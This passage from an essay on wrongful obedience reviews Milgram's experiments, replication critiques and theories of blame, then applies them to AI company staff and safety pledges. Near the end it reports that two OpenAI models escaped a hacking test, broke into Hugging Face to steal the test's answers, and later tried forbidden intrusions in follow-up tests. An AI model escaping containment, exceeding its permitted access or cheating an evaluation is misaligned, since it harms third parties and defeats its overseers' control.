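In a study published in *Political Psychology*, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy used the archive to examine whether obedient participants had followed the experimenter's instructions at all. They analysed 136 complete recordings from four versions close to the baseline, according to Petrova's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (2026). For every shock, the participant was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever someone skipped a step or performed it in a way that defeated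 its purpose.

None of the fully obedient participants followed the procedure from start to finish. They always pressed the switch, but on average 48.4 per cent of their sequences contained at least one violation. Participants who later quit averaged 30.6 per cent while they were still giving shocks, and several of them made no mistakes until they refused. The most common violation in the obedient sessions was reading the next question while the learner was still screaming. He could not have heard it, so he was bound to fail and receive another shock.

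Violations were rare at first, rose steeply once the learner protested, and stayed high after he fell silent. People who quit early never reached the late stage, when nearly everyone still taking part was breaking the rules. Some of the gap between 30.6 and 48.4 per cent may therefore reflect how long people stayed rather than what they were like. Comparing people at the same voltages would be fairer.

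The experimenter rarely corrected any of this. Kaposi and Sumeghy think his silence helped turn a supposedly scientific procedure into plain violence, and that it may have coerced participants, because the rules had collapsed while the demand for shocks remained. That is possible, but the tapes cannot show what participants were thinking, as the researchers accept. A participant might talk over the screams because he was panicking, because he wanted to get it over with, or because he had decided the experiment was a sham and no longer cared about the word pairs. The recordings do rule out the idea that obedient participants were carefully doing a job, which bears on the theories of motive discussed next.

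The finding does little to support the excuse. The experimenter had not ordered participants to read questions over a man's screams, and they could have waited for quiet without defying anyone.

### Prisons, seminarians, phone booths and lines

Milgram's work was never the only support for situationism. Some of the other famous studies have fared worse.

In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a mock jail. He stopped it after six days because of the guards' cruelty, which he attributed to the situation and the uniforms. In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier, who had searched the archives at length and interviewed 15 of the participants, concluded that the staff had told the guards a good deal about how to behave. *Manufacturing Pessimism* describes coaching that covered blindfolds and strip searches and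 was meant to create fear and a sense of arbitrary power. The published account of the experiment omitted most of this coaching. When psychologists ran a prison study with the BBC and did not coach the guards, no such tyranny developed.

The Stanford study no longer supports the claim that a role is enough to make people cruel. It may still show that some young men will mistreat others when the people in charge want them to. But Milgram had already shown something like that, with far more participants and a clearer measure.

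Darley and Batson's study of hurried seminary students has not collapsed in the same way, but it had only 40 participants. Five of the eight unhurried students stopped to help (63 per cent), compared with one of the ten in the most hurried group (10 per cent). If two more of the unhurried students had walked on, their rate would have fallen to 38 per cent. Hurry probably does reduce helping, but the sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of how much. Darley and Batson also pointed out that the hurried students were on their way to help someone else who was waiting for them, so they may have failed to stop because they felt conflicted rather than because they were callous.

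The phone booth study is the weakest of the classic experiments. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a telephone's coin return helped a woman pick up papers she had dropped, compared with one of 25 who had found nothing. Philosophers made much of this result because a dime seems too trivial to decide whether someone is kind. Such a large difference from finding a dime should have aroused more suspicion at the time. Two attempts to repeat the result later in the 1970s found no such effect.

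Solomon Asch's line-judging study from the 1950s has held up best. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after actors had all given the same wrong answer. About three-quarters of the participants went along with the actors at least once. Overall, participants did so in about 32 per cent of the trials in which the actors answered wrongly. In 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when participants were paid for correct answers. *Manufacturing Pessimism* does not dispute Asch's numbers but objects that textbooks dwell on the 32 per cent and neglect the other 68 per cent of trials, in which people gave the right answer against a unanimous group.

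The psychologist Jan-Erik Lönnqvist's case is mostly about how findings are selected for attention. He argues that journals, newspapers and teachers reward bleak findings, and that experts gain authority from the idea that ordinary people need correcting. In the three introductory textbooks he measured, subjects such as prejudice, conformity and aggression took up nearly four times as many pages as helping and cooperation. The count is crude, since a chapter on prejudice may be about how to reduce it. Lönnqvist is probably right about why these studies became famous, but that does not settle whether their findings are true. Some of the other effects he discusses, such as hand-washing relieving guilt, shrank or vanished when researchers repeated the studies with larger samples. The obedience effect has not, although nobody has been able to test it as strictly.

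### What is left of the first step

Experiments in several countries and decades have found high rates of compliance, with either scientists or a television presenter giving the orders, so the excuse argument's claim that most people comply doesn't depend on something peculiar to Milgram's laboratory. But most people complied only in some set-ups, and the claim becomes doubtful once we consider what participants believed.

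If Milgram's overall figures on belief also applied to the baseline condition, where about 65 per cent obeyed, then about 31 per cent of participants went to 450 volts fully convinced that the shocks were real, and about 48 per cent did so thinking they were at least probably real. These are rough estimates, and they are too low if obedient people exaggerated their doubts afterwards. Even the lower figure is alarming, though neither is a majority.

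Anyone who defends an employee by arguing that most people would have done the same has to say what she believed. If she was sure that the work would do serious harm, the experiments do not establish that most people would have gone along with it. They come closer to establishing this if she only suspected harm and relied on her employer's assurances. But then much of her defence is that she had reason to think no one would get hurt, and that excuse does not require Milgram's experiments.

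## Why participants continued, and whether commitment makes blame heavier

Imagine three participants who all went to 450 volts. One felt the decision was no longer his, another thought research on learning was worth a stranger's pain, and the third was sure Yale would not let anyone come to serious harm. They pressed the same switches, but few people would blame them equally. Psychologists still disagree about which of these men was typical.

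### Feeling like an instrument

Milgram proposed in his 1974 book that authority can put a person into an *agentic state*. Someone in this state stops seeing himself as responsible for what he does and sees himself as an instrument of another person's wishes. He focuses so closely on the task that he loses sight of its consequences.

This fits badly with what happened in the laboratory. Haslam, Reicher and Birney point out in *Questioning authority* that participants were visibly torn between the experimenter and the learner, rather than calmly ignoring the learner's screams. Someone who has stopped paying attention to the learner has no reason to argue on his behalf, or to keep pressing the lowest switch while telling the experimenter otherwise, as some participants did when the experimenter left the room.

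Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, tested the claim about responsibility with beetles instead of people as the victims. An experimenter told participants to drop live beetles one by one into an electric grinder, where a hidden compartment caught them unharmed. Some participants got only this instruction, while others also got a reminder that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, 22 of 23 people went through with it under the plain instruction, compared with 7 of 22 who got the reminder. In the second, the figures were 22 of 31 and 11 of 30.

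The plain demand clearly had an effect, but the people who complied did not pass the responsibility to the experimenter. In the second experiment they rated their own responsibility for the live beetles close to the top of a nine-point scale, and higher than for grinding coffee beans or dead beetles. They did so even though the experimenter first answered any objection by saying that he himself was responsible, which is the transfer Milgram had in mind. Skin conductance, a measure of arousal, also rose after the apparent killing among those who complied, but not among those who refused.

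Killing beetles is not the same as harming people, and with only 33 compliant participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between those who got the reminder and those who did not. Participants may have meant only that they had caused the deaths, which is compatible with thinking someone else was to blame. But ratings near the maximum are hard to reconcile with the theory that obedient people feel like tools.

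A weaker version of Milgram's idea has better support. Emilie Caspar, a psychologist at Ghent University, has spent a decade studying the sense of agency in people who give real, mildly painful shocks on command. Her method relies on people's tendency to underestimate the time between their action and its result when they feel they caused that result. In the earlier experiments that Le and Caspar review in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, people acting on orders underestimated this time less than people who chose freely, and they also rated themselves as less responsible.

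These results are compatible with the beetle experiments, because an order can weaken the feeling of control without removing it. Caspar compared obeying an order with choosing freely, whereas Götz and colleagues found that people who had complied, with or without a reminder, still felt highly responsible.

A weakened feeling of control is a poor excuse. The same effect appears, less strongly, when people follow instructions in tasks that harm nobody. A cook who follows a recipe may feel less in control of the dish than one who improvises, but he still made it. The experimenters in this research also threatened nobody, and some participants refused. At most, the effect might reduce blame. If people normally stop themselves from hurting others partly because they feel that they are the ones doing it, then an order makes stopping somewhat harder.

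### Why the firmest order failed

Milgram's prods ranged from a polite request to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, note that participants typically refused when they heard that last prod, but were much more inclined to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it. If participants had obeyed simply because someone ordered them to, a firmer order should have worked better than a mild one.

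This comparison is imperfect because the experimenter used the fourth prod only when the other three had failed, so the people who heard it were already the most reluctant to continue. To address this, Haslam, Reicher and Birney compared the prods in a controlled experiment with a milder task. The appeal to the experiment's needs again worked best, and prods phrased as orders failed.

The fourth prod is a firm order, but it is also a false statement about the participant's freedom, and it practically provokes him to prove it wrong, as Gretchen Brandt did. Ordinary instructions still mattered a great deal. Obedience collapsed when the experimenter let participants choose the shock, and in the beetle experiments merely reminding participants that they were free to choose cut compliance sharply. The failure of the fourth prod is evidence against the view that people submit to the force of a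 command. Participants readily took direction from a man whose right to give it they accepted, but resisted when he openly tried to override them.

### Following a cause

*Engaged followership* is the theory that people carry out harmful instructions because they identify with the authority and its cause. Reicher, Haslam and Smith proposed it in *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012) as a replacement for the agentic state. On their account, Milgram's participants identified with the experimenter and the science he stood for, but also with the learner as a fellow member of the public. They continued when they identified more strongly with the experimenter. This would explain why participants obeyed less when the learner was in the room or was a friend, and when the experimenter was away.

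The theory fits the pattern of results well, but the evidence for it is weaker than the fit suggests. Reicher and colleagues showed that obedience was higher in the versions that should have encouraged people to identify with the experimenter. However, their estimates of identification came from academic psychologists and first-year psychology students, not from Milgram's participants. Many of the academics must have known roughly how the famous versions came out, which could have influenced their ratings.

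Supporters also cite the lower obedience in the Bridgeport office, where science had less prestige, but that drop was small enough to be chance.

After the experiments, Milgram explained the project to participants and praised their contribution to science. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015) found that the most noticeable thing about the participants' written replies was how pleased they were to have taken part. One man urged Milgram to continue his experiments because the world needed "every bit of goodness". But the participants had good reason to feel pleased by then, having learned that they had shocked nobody and that a Yale professor was grateful to them, so their replies can't show what they were thinking at 300 volts.

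In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues tested online whether belief in a scientific cause makes people go further, by varying the cause. Participants saw 30 photographs of increasingly nice groups, from the Ku Klux Klan to a family walking in a park. They had to choose an insulting adjective for each group, such as "stupid" or "cruel", so the task became nastier as it went on. They could stop at any time. Some participants believed they were helping neuroscience, and others social science, which people tend to see as less scientific.

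| Study | Participants analysed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 postgraduates | Neuroscience group completed 22.8 pictures on average, social science group 18.1 |
| 2 | 396 of 520 recruits | 27.5 against 25.8, but no effect when the analysis included all 520 |
| 3 | 382 | No difference |
| 4 | 306 | No comparison of causes; people who saw the study as proper science valued it more and trusted the researchers more, which in turn went with continuing further |

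In the second study, the researchers left out 124 people whose comments did not clearly show that they had understood the task. That may have been sensible, but a result that depends on it is fragile. The researchers suggest that the third study failed because the pandemic had raised the standing of social science. This is possible, and participants did rate the two fields as equally important, but it is an explanation after the fact. Another difficulty is that how worthwhile people in that study found the research had almost no relation to how far they went (a correlation of 0.08). Feeling obliged to the researchers (0.15) and being interested in the payment (0.16) were slightly better predictors.

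Le and Caspar asked the same question using real shocks. They divided participants into those who identified more and less with the experimenter, and found no difference in how often the two groups refused to hurt the victim. Identification did seem to affect the sense of agency, since people who identified less with the experimenter felt more in control when they refused than when they obeyed, while those who identified more showed no such difference. This finding is tentative because the researchers had not registered a prediction about it in advance, and they measured identification rather than producing it. They also report that several earlier attempts failed to find a link between identification and obedience. A 2022 experiment by Caspar's group did find one, but it disappeared when the analysis accounted for other factors.

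Some participants probably continued because they believed in the research, and belief in a cause can make harmful work easier to do. But nobody has yet shown that this is why most of them continued.

### Trust and pressure

In 2017 the sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analysed interviews that Milgram's staff had recorded straight after the sessions. Many participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Only 11 of 46 volunteered that the experiment's importance had persuaded them to continue.

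Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, offer two answers. The first is that the interviews put participants on the defensive. A person who thinks he is accused of hurting someone will naturally say that he expected no harm, and may not think of praising science. That is a fair point, and a reason to treat the number 11 as a low estimate. Their second answer is that trusting the experimenter is itself a sign of identifying with him.

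That answer stretches the theory too far. Passengers trust a pilot without sharing the airline's goals. If any trust counts as engaged followership, it is hard to think of a reason for cooperating that would count against the theory. The answer also blurs trust and commitment, and the difference matters a great deal for blame. Someone who trusts the experimenter thinks that nobody will be seriously hurt, while someone committed to the cause may think that somebody will be and that the harm is worth it.

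Götz and colleagues suggest another motive. They think people who begin a task together come to feel that they owe it to each other to finish, which makes it hard for either to let the other down. On the recordings of their first experiment, most obedient participants seemed to feel obliged to do as the experimenter said, rather than won over by his purpose, and the prod about the purpose of the research persuaded few of them. Their explanation also fits the stilted politeness with which many of Milgram's participants objected and then carried on.

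Other critics think participants continued because the experimenter wore them down. Haslam and colleagues summarise this work, including Gina Perry's charge that Milgram failed to report how the experimenter steered people towards obedience, and research on the unscripted arguments the experimenter used with people who wavered. Kaposi and Sumeghy found that the official procedure had broken down in the obedient sessions, which lends this view some support. The view also explains why so many people kept going while begging to stop, which is hard to account for with engaged followership.

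But the experimenter's persistence cannot be the whole explanation either. He never threatened anyone, and his most openly coercive sentence was his least successful. However much he insisted, he could not get most people to go on shocking a friend or relative. His persistence would reduce a participant's blame somewhat, as it would for a shopper who signs a contract after three hours with a salesman, but it falls far short of the threats that normally make coercion an excuse.

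### Does believing in the work make it worse?

The agentic state and the coercion reading both make participants look less responsible for what they did. Engaged followership makes them look more responsible, and Haslam and Reicher conclude that people who do evil for an authority act "out of choice not by necessity" and should be judged accordingly. Their main example is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of millions of Jews to their deaths and later claimed to have been following orders. Historians have since shown that he worked out much of the detail himself and defied his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when he thought Himmler was becoming too lenient.

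We can spell out the argument as follows:

1. A committed follower does harmful work because she believes in its purpose.
2. Someone who acts on her own view of what is worth doing owns the act more fully than someone who gives in reluctantly.
3. The more fully a person owns a wrongful act, the more she is to blame for it.
4. So a committed follower is more to blame than a reluctant one.

Step 2 is attractive, and it has support among philosophers who base responsibility on whether a person endorses her own motives. The argument certainly rules out one excuse, because a person who believed in the work cannot also plead that she was only doing as she was told.

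However, losing an excuse is different from deserving extra blame. If a driver's claim that his brakes failed turns out to be false, he is as guilty as any other careless driver, but no guiltier. It also isn't obvious that the believer's mistake is worse than the reluctant follower's weakness. A man who thinks the shocks are wrong, but gives them because refusing would be embarrassing, is acting against his own conscience, while the believer is at least doing what she thinks is right.

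The example of Eichmann makes the argument look stronger than it is because murder was part of the cause he believed in. Nobody at Yale wanted the learner to suffer for its own sake. Greater commitment means greater malice when harm is the goal. To judge people who accept harm for the sake of something else, we need to know how good their goal was, how likely the harm was and whether they had any right to impose it.

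Sincere belief in a good cause can reduce blame, because part of what people resent in a wrongdoer is ill will. A tester who hides a dangerous result because she thinks doing so will save lives shows less ill will than one who hides it for a bonus. But someone can care about humanity and still disregard a particular person. A participant who kept shocking a screaming man because he cared deeply about education was not cruel, but he gave almost no weight to the man's pleas to be let out.

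A second difficulty for the argument is that leaders can create commitment. *Questioning authority* describes Milgram's efforts to win participants over to his scientific goals before, during and after the sessions. The archive study concludes that the worst ethical fault in his research was that it made harming someone seem virtuous. If an authority deliberately produced the belief that a follower acted on, it seems odd to treat that belief as proof that the act was wholly hers.

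How far a leader's influence excuses an employee depends on how the leader used it. If the leader lied to her about the facts, she may be excused entirely, like the employee whose manager forged a retest. If the leader persuaded her with arguments she could have checked, she has much less of an excuse. An employee usually has months, colleagues and the internet to help her check, whereas Milgram's participants had under an hour, no one to consult and a man in a laboratory coat beside them. A leader who talks hundreds of people into harmful work may be more to blame than any of them, but that doesn't make any of them innocent, because blame isn't a fixed sum to be divided among them.

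The argument fails at its first step for followers who trusted the authority to prevent harm, because they did not knowingly accept harm for a cause. They acted on a belief about the facts, and we should ask whether that belief was reasonable. At 75 volts, it was reasonable to think that a famous university had made the experiment safe. By 330 volts, the learner had screamed to be let out and the experimenter had insisted on continuing regardless, which gave participants a reason to stop relying on his assurances. Trust is therefore a good excuse early in the session and a steadily worse one later, even though the learner was in fact safe throughout.

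### Those who stay because rivals would be worse

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, a frontier AI company. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the post within days.

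According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He thought many of his colleagues at OpenAI stayed because they had not really taken in what was at stake. Those at Anthropic had, he thought, but they stayed because "they believe no one else will act responsibly", as CTech quotes him, and so felt they must do it themselves.

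Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his account of its staff is one man's impression. He seems to have had little to gain from it. He told Madison Mills of Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. In the same interview, published as *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

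Several people who still worked at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said he believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

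The fullest answer came from Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity. He said that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible companies, which would misuse the technology or build it less safely. He added that many employees desperately want to slow down. In July, he and more than a thousand others across the industry had signed an open letter to that effect. He works on safety because he hopes it will make catastrophe less likely.

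Anthropic's leaders made a similar case. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he favours pacing development over halting it. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo objects that this position accepts the danger but lets Anthropic set its own speed. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic says it is acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

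These people claim that staying is right, or at least the best choice available, because the world would be in more danger if the careful people left. In the terms of the excuse argument, this is a justification, so if it succeeds, there is nothing to excuse. None of them says what an obedient participant might say, that a boss made them do it or that most people in their position would have done the same.

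The justification works for a particular employee only if three things are true. Rivals would behave worse if her company fell behind, the company's presence at the front makes the race safer on balance rather than faster, and her own work contributes more to the safety than to the speed. Marks has a relatively strong case on the third point because he works on safety, although his research may also help his employer sell models. A pretraining researcher, as Coxon was, makes the models more capable, so she has to rely much more on the claim that her company will use its lead well.

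Staff at every leading company could sincerely believe that theirs is the most responsible, though at most one group would be right. But they could all be right that the others would carry on if their own company stopped alone. This is a real coordination problem, so someone can consistently keep working while campaigning for everyone to slow down, although Coxon had heard the same reasoning and decided it was not good enough. It would be unfair to call someone who does both a hypocrite, but it is reasonable to ask what she does to bring about the slowdown and what would persuade her that the reasoning no longer held.

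If the justification fails, an employee's commitment does not automatically make her more blameworthy. Someone who works to prevent a catastrophe she fears shows no ill will, even if she has misjudged how to prevent it. The stronger complaint is that billions of people exposed to the risk have had no say. An employee who is confident that her company should run the risk for their sake is making a choice that they might well reject.

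She also has reason to distrust her confidence. Believing that the work must go on is convenient for people whose salaries and shares depend on it, and Marks himself mentions commercial incentives. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders have misled people and that the company needs to appear to share its employees' values to keep them. These are allegations, and plenty of employees held these views about AI before they joined. But employees can investigate the allegations in a way that Milgram's participants could not investigate the experimenter, and the more an employee relies on her leaders' good intentions, the more she ought to investigate them.

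The best excuse Milgram's participants had was that they trusted the experts to prevent serious harm. An OpenAI employee who has never thought hard about the danger may still have this excuse, though it is weaker now that researchers in her own industry are describing the danger in public. An employee who accepts Hubinger's view that there is no plan yet can hardly use it. She may reasonably trust her colleagues to be honest and try their best, but she cannot say she was relying on them to have made the technology safe.

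## How small steps lead to large wrongs

A participant's trust that Yale would keep the learner safe was a good reason to continue at 75 volts but a poor one by 330 volts. There were 16 switches in between, each 15 volts higher than the last, and it is hard to say at which one a dull memory experiment became a serious wrong.

Small steps also make refusing awkward. Suppose a man has just given 210 volts and the experimenter tells him to give 225. If he objects that 225 is too much, he has no good explanation for why 210 was all right. To refuse, he more or less has to admit that he has already done wrong, and with every switch he has more to admit.

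The reasoning that carries him along goes roughly like this:

1. It is permissible to give a willing volunteer 15 volts.
2. If a shock is permissible, so is one that is 15 volts stronger.
3. So it is permissible to give him 450 volts.

Anyone who accepts step 2 can apply it 29 times and reach the last switch. That conclusion is absurd, so step 2 must be false. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Heaps exist even though nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make one. Similarly, a participant can know that 450 volts is well past the point where the shocks became wrong without knowing exactly which switch that was.

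Step 2 also ignores everything except the voltage, and at 150 volts something else changed.

### The first demand to be let out

In the versions with spoken protests, the learner grunted at the lower shocks and first demanded to be released at 150 volts. In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008), the psychologist Dominic Packer pooled eight of Milgram's experiments and found that participants in all eight were most likely to refuse at 150 volts. Experiments with less obedience overall had more refusals at that voltage, and Packer found no such relation at any other. Refusals did not increase as the learner's expressions of pain grew worse.

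In Milgram's first published version, the learner made no sound at 150 volts, and Macmillan's table of the results shows that nobody stopped there. So 150 volts was a turning point in other versions because of what the learner said, not because the number had become alarming.

In the version with the heart condition, refusals fell sharply after the first demand. Seven of the 40 men had refused by that point, and only seven more refused over the last 20 switches. On average, about 1 per cent of the remaining participants refused at each switch, although the learner was screaming for much of that time.

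Packer suggests that the people who refused were responding to the learner's right to leave rather than to his suffering. This makes moral sense. Only the learner's consent could have made the shocks acceptable, and at 150 volts he withdrew it. A participant could stop there without condemning anything he had already done, but if he stopped at 195 volts, he would have to explain why he had ignored the learner at 150. That may be why so few people stopped later, though a simpler explanation is that those most willing to refuse had already stopped.

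The evidence for Packer's interpretation has limits. The demand at 150 volts was also the learner's first strong protest, so the data don't show whether participants stopped because they respected his rights or because his shouting surprised them. The relation with overall obedience is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on only eight experiments. Refusals at 150 volts also make up a large part of all refusals, so more of them would tend to mean lower overall obedience anyway.

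Still, the finding counts against the excuse that the steps were too gradual to notice. Early on, when stopping would have caused them little embarrassment, participants in these versions heard a clear signal that the situation had changed, and most of them carried on.

### Luban on corrupted judgment

The philosopher and legal ethicist David Luban gave an influential account of how small steps lead people to large wrongs in his essay *The Ethics of Wrongful Obedience* (2000). One of his main examples is a scandal at the law firm that defended Kodak in the 1970s against an antitrust suit by a smaller company, Berkey Photo. Mahlon Perkins, a respected partner, swore that he had destroyed documents that were in fact in his office. Joseph Fortenberry, a junior lawyer who worked for him, knew the statement was false and did not report it. Perkins later confessed, and a judge sentenced him to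 a month in prison.

Luban compares Fortenberry's position with that of Milgram's participants. Lawyers in large cases routinely withhold documents on grounds that are weak but arguable. A lawyer who has done this for years may see a lie about a suitcase of papers as only slightly worse than ordinary practice.

Luban's argument depends on people's wish to think well of themselves. After giving one shock, a participant would rather believe it was acceptable than believe he had done wrong. He then judges the next shock, which is only slightly stronger, by comparing it with the one he has already accepted. His first judgment was sound, because the earliest shocks were mild and the learner had volunteered. Milgram's own theory of the agentic state holds that the participant stops treating the decision as his, whereas Luban thinks he keeps judging, but by a standard that shifts as he gives more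 shocks.

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman found some support for this kind of drift in 2009. Their participants played auditors who approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. They accepted inflated estimates more readily when the figures had risen gradually over many rounds than when they had jumped. However, approving a bad estimate is very different from hurting someone.

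Milgram's data cannot show how much the small steps contributed to obedience. When he let participants choose the shock level themselves, he removed both the experimenter's orders and the required step-by-step increase. He never ran the obvious test of ordering people to start at 450 volts.

The participants' misery is a bigger problem for Luban's theory. If a man's standards had shifted enough to make 300 volts seem acceptable, he should have been fairly calm about giving it. The distress suggests that many participants could still tell right from wrong but did not act on that judgment. The theory seems to better explain those who continued comfortably, and perhaps office life, where people have more time to get used to what they are doing.

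Luban does not accept that corrupted judgment excuses the people who obeyed, and there is a good reason to agree with him. The tester whose manager showed her a forged retest had an excuse because someone else had deceived her and she could not have known better. But a person whose standards slip one step at a time does much of the deceiving herself, because she does not want to think badly of what she did yesterday. We likewise don't usually excuse a miser whose years of small economies have taught him to see generosity as waste.

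The small steps may still reduce blame, especially if someone else designed them. Milgram chose a harmless beginning and 15-volt increments, and his participants had less than an hour to notice what was happening. A manager who asks staff for a slightly rosier safety report each month, knowing they would refuse to write the final version if asked for it at the start, is manipulating them in a similar way. The staff are less to blame than if they had written the final version at the first request.

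### Walking in with open eyes

It also matters whether the person could see where the steps were leading. Milgram's participants could to some extent, because the whole row of labelled switches was in front of them from the start and they knew that each wrong answer meant moving up one switch. But they did not know that the learner's mistakes were scripted, so they could reasonably expect him to learn, and probably few of them foresaw how hard it would be to stop.

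Philosophers use the word "tracing" for blaming someone for a failure because of an earlier choice that led to it. The standard example is a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to brake in time, but he is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. Tracing works only as far as the person could have foreseen the danger. It therefore applies more easily to an employee who has read about Milgram and expects her employer to ask for steadily riskier work than to one of Milgram's volunteers, who answered a newspaper advertisement for a memory study.

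Someone who enters the sequence knowingly has less excuse, but she is not necessarily at fault for entering it. Luban's *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021) describes this dilemma for officials who serve a government they find abhorrent. Staying can harden them to wrongdoing and help harden their colleagues, but it may be their only chance to make the government's policies less bad. If an employee has such a reason to take a job, we can't blame her for taking it, though we can blame her if she did so without any idea of what would make her stop.

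### Larger models and lines drawn in advance

Frontier AI companies also proceed by steps. They build a model, test it, release it, and then build a more capable one. After each release without disaster, staff can easily justify the next by saying that the last model was fine and this one is only somewhat better.

That argument can fail without warning. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for handling severe risks, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. If earlier models were safe because they were weak, we can learn little from their record about a strong model. An employee who worked on five harmless models has learned something about her company's competence, but she can't conclude from them that the sixth is harmless.

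A company can guard against drifting standards by deciding where to stop before it gets there. OpenAI, for example, set "High" and "Critical" levels of capability for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI pledged that once a model reached the Critical level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

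A limit that a company wrote down in advance could give employees a reason to stop, as the learner's demand at 150 volts did for participants. An engineer can say that the company has reached its own limit without saying that her work on the previous model was wrong. People also set the limit before they had a nearly finished product to defend, when their judgment was presumably better.

But the learner's demand came from the person at risk, whereas OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed the line. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. The pledge is also easier to satisfy than it first appears, because OpenAI promised to halt until it had *specified* adequate safeguards, and it decides what counts as adequate.

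### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that they hacked the systems around the test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype.

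In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) asked outside experts whether the prototype met the Critical definition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked very much as if it did. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading, but noted that the words "of all severity levels" left room for argument because the attack may not have used the most serious kinds of flaw.

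That loophole is narrower than it looks, because the alternative definition, which covers new attacks on well-protected targets, does not mention severity. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack was not new enough or that Hugging Face was not well enough protected, but it made neither argument to Nolan. Its spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a review, but did not answer the question.

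OpenAI did stop work on the prototype. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the company as saying it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. But the pledge was meant to apply to the development of dangerous models in general, and the next one was already being developed.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level. It also said that Astra had played no part in the July attack and that OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

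OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) eleven days later. The company had stopped one form of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the models it intended to release next, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had underlined the urgency.

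OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical, judged its safeguards good enough for release, and called Astra the first model to receive that designation, which implies that OpenAI had not classed the July prototype as Critical. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first saying that it might have crossed the Critical threshold.

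Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on how strictly one reads it. The company continued smaller-scale development of Astra under tighter controls. It can reply that it had promised to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it announced stricter ones on the same day it announced its concern. That may well be correct, but many outsiders who read "halt further development" in 2025 probably expected a longer and more complete pause.

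The pause led OpenAI to isolate its training systems more strictly and to require monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. In tests modelled on the July attack, Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into forbidden systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The company designed these tests for a failure it already knew about, so they are weaker evidence about failures it hasn't seen. Even so, OpenAI stopped for two weeks to improve safety, whereas fully obedient participants never stopped to make the experiment safer for the learner.

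### Moving the line

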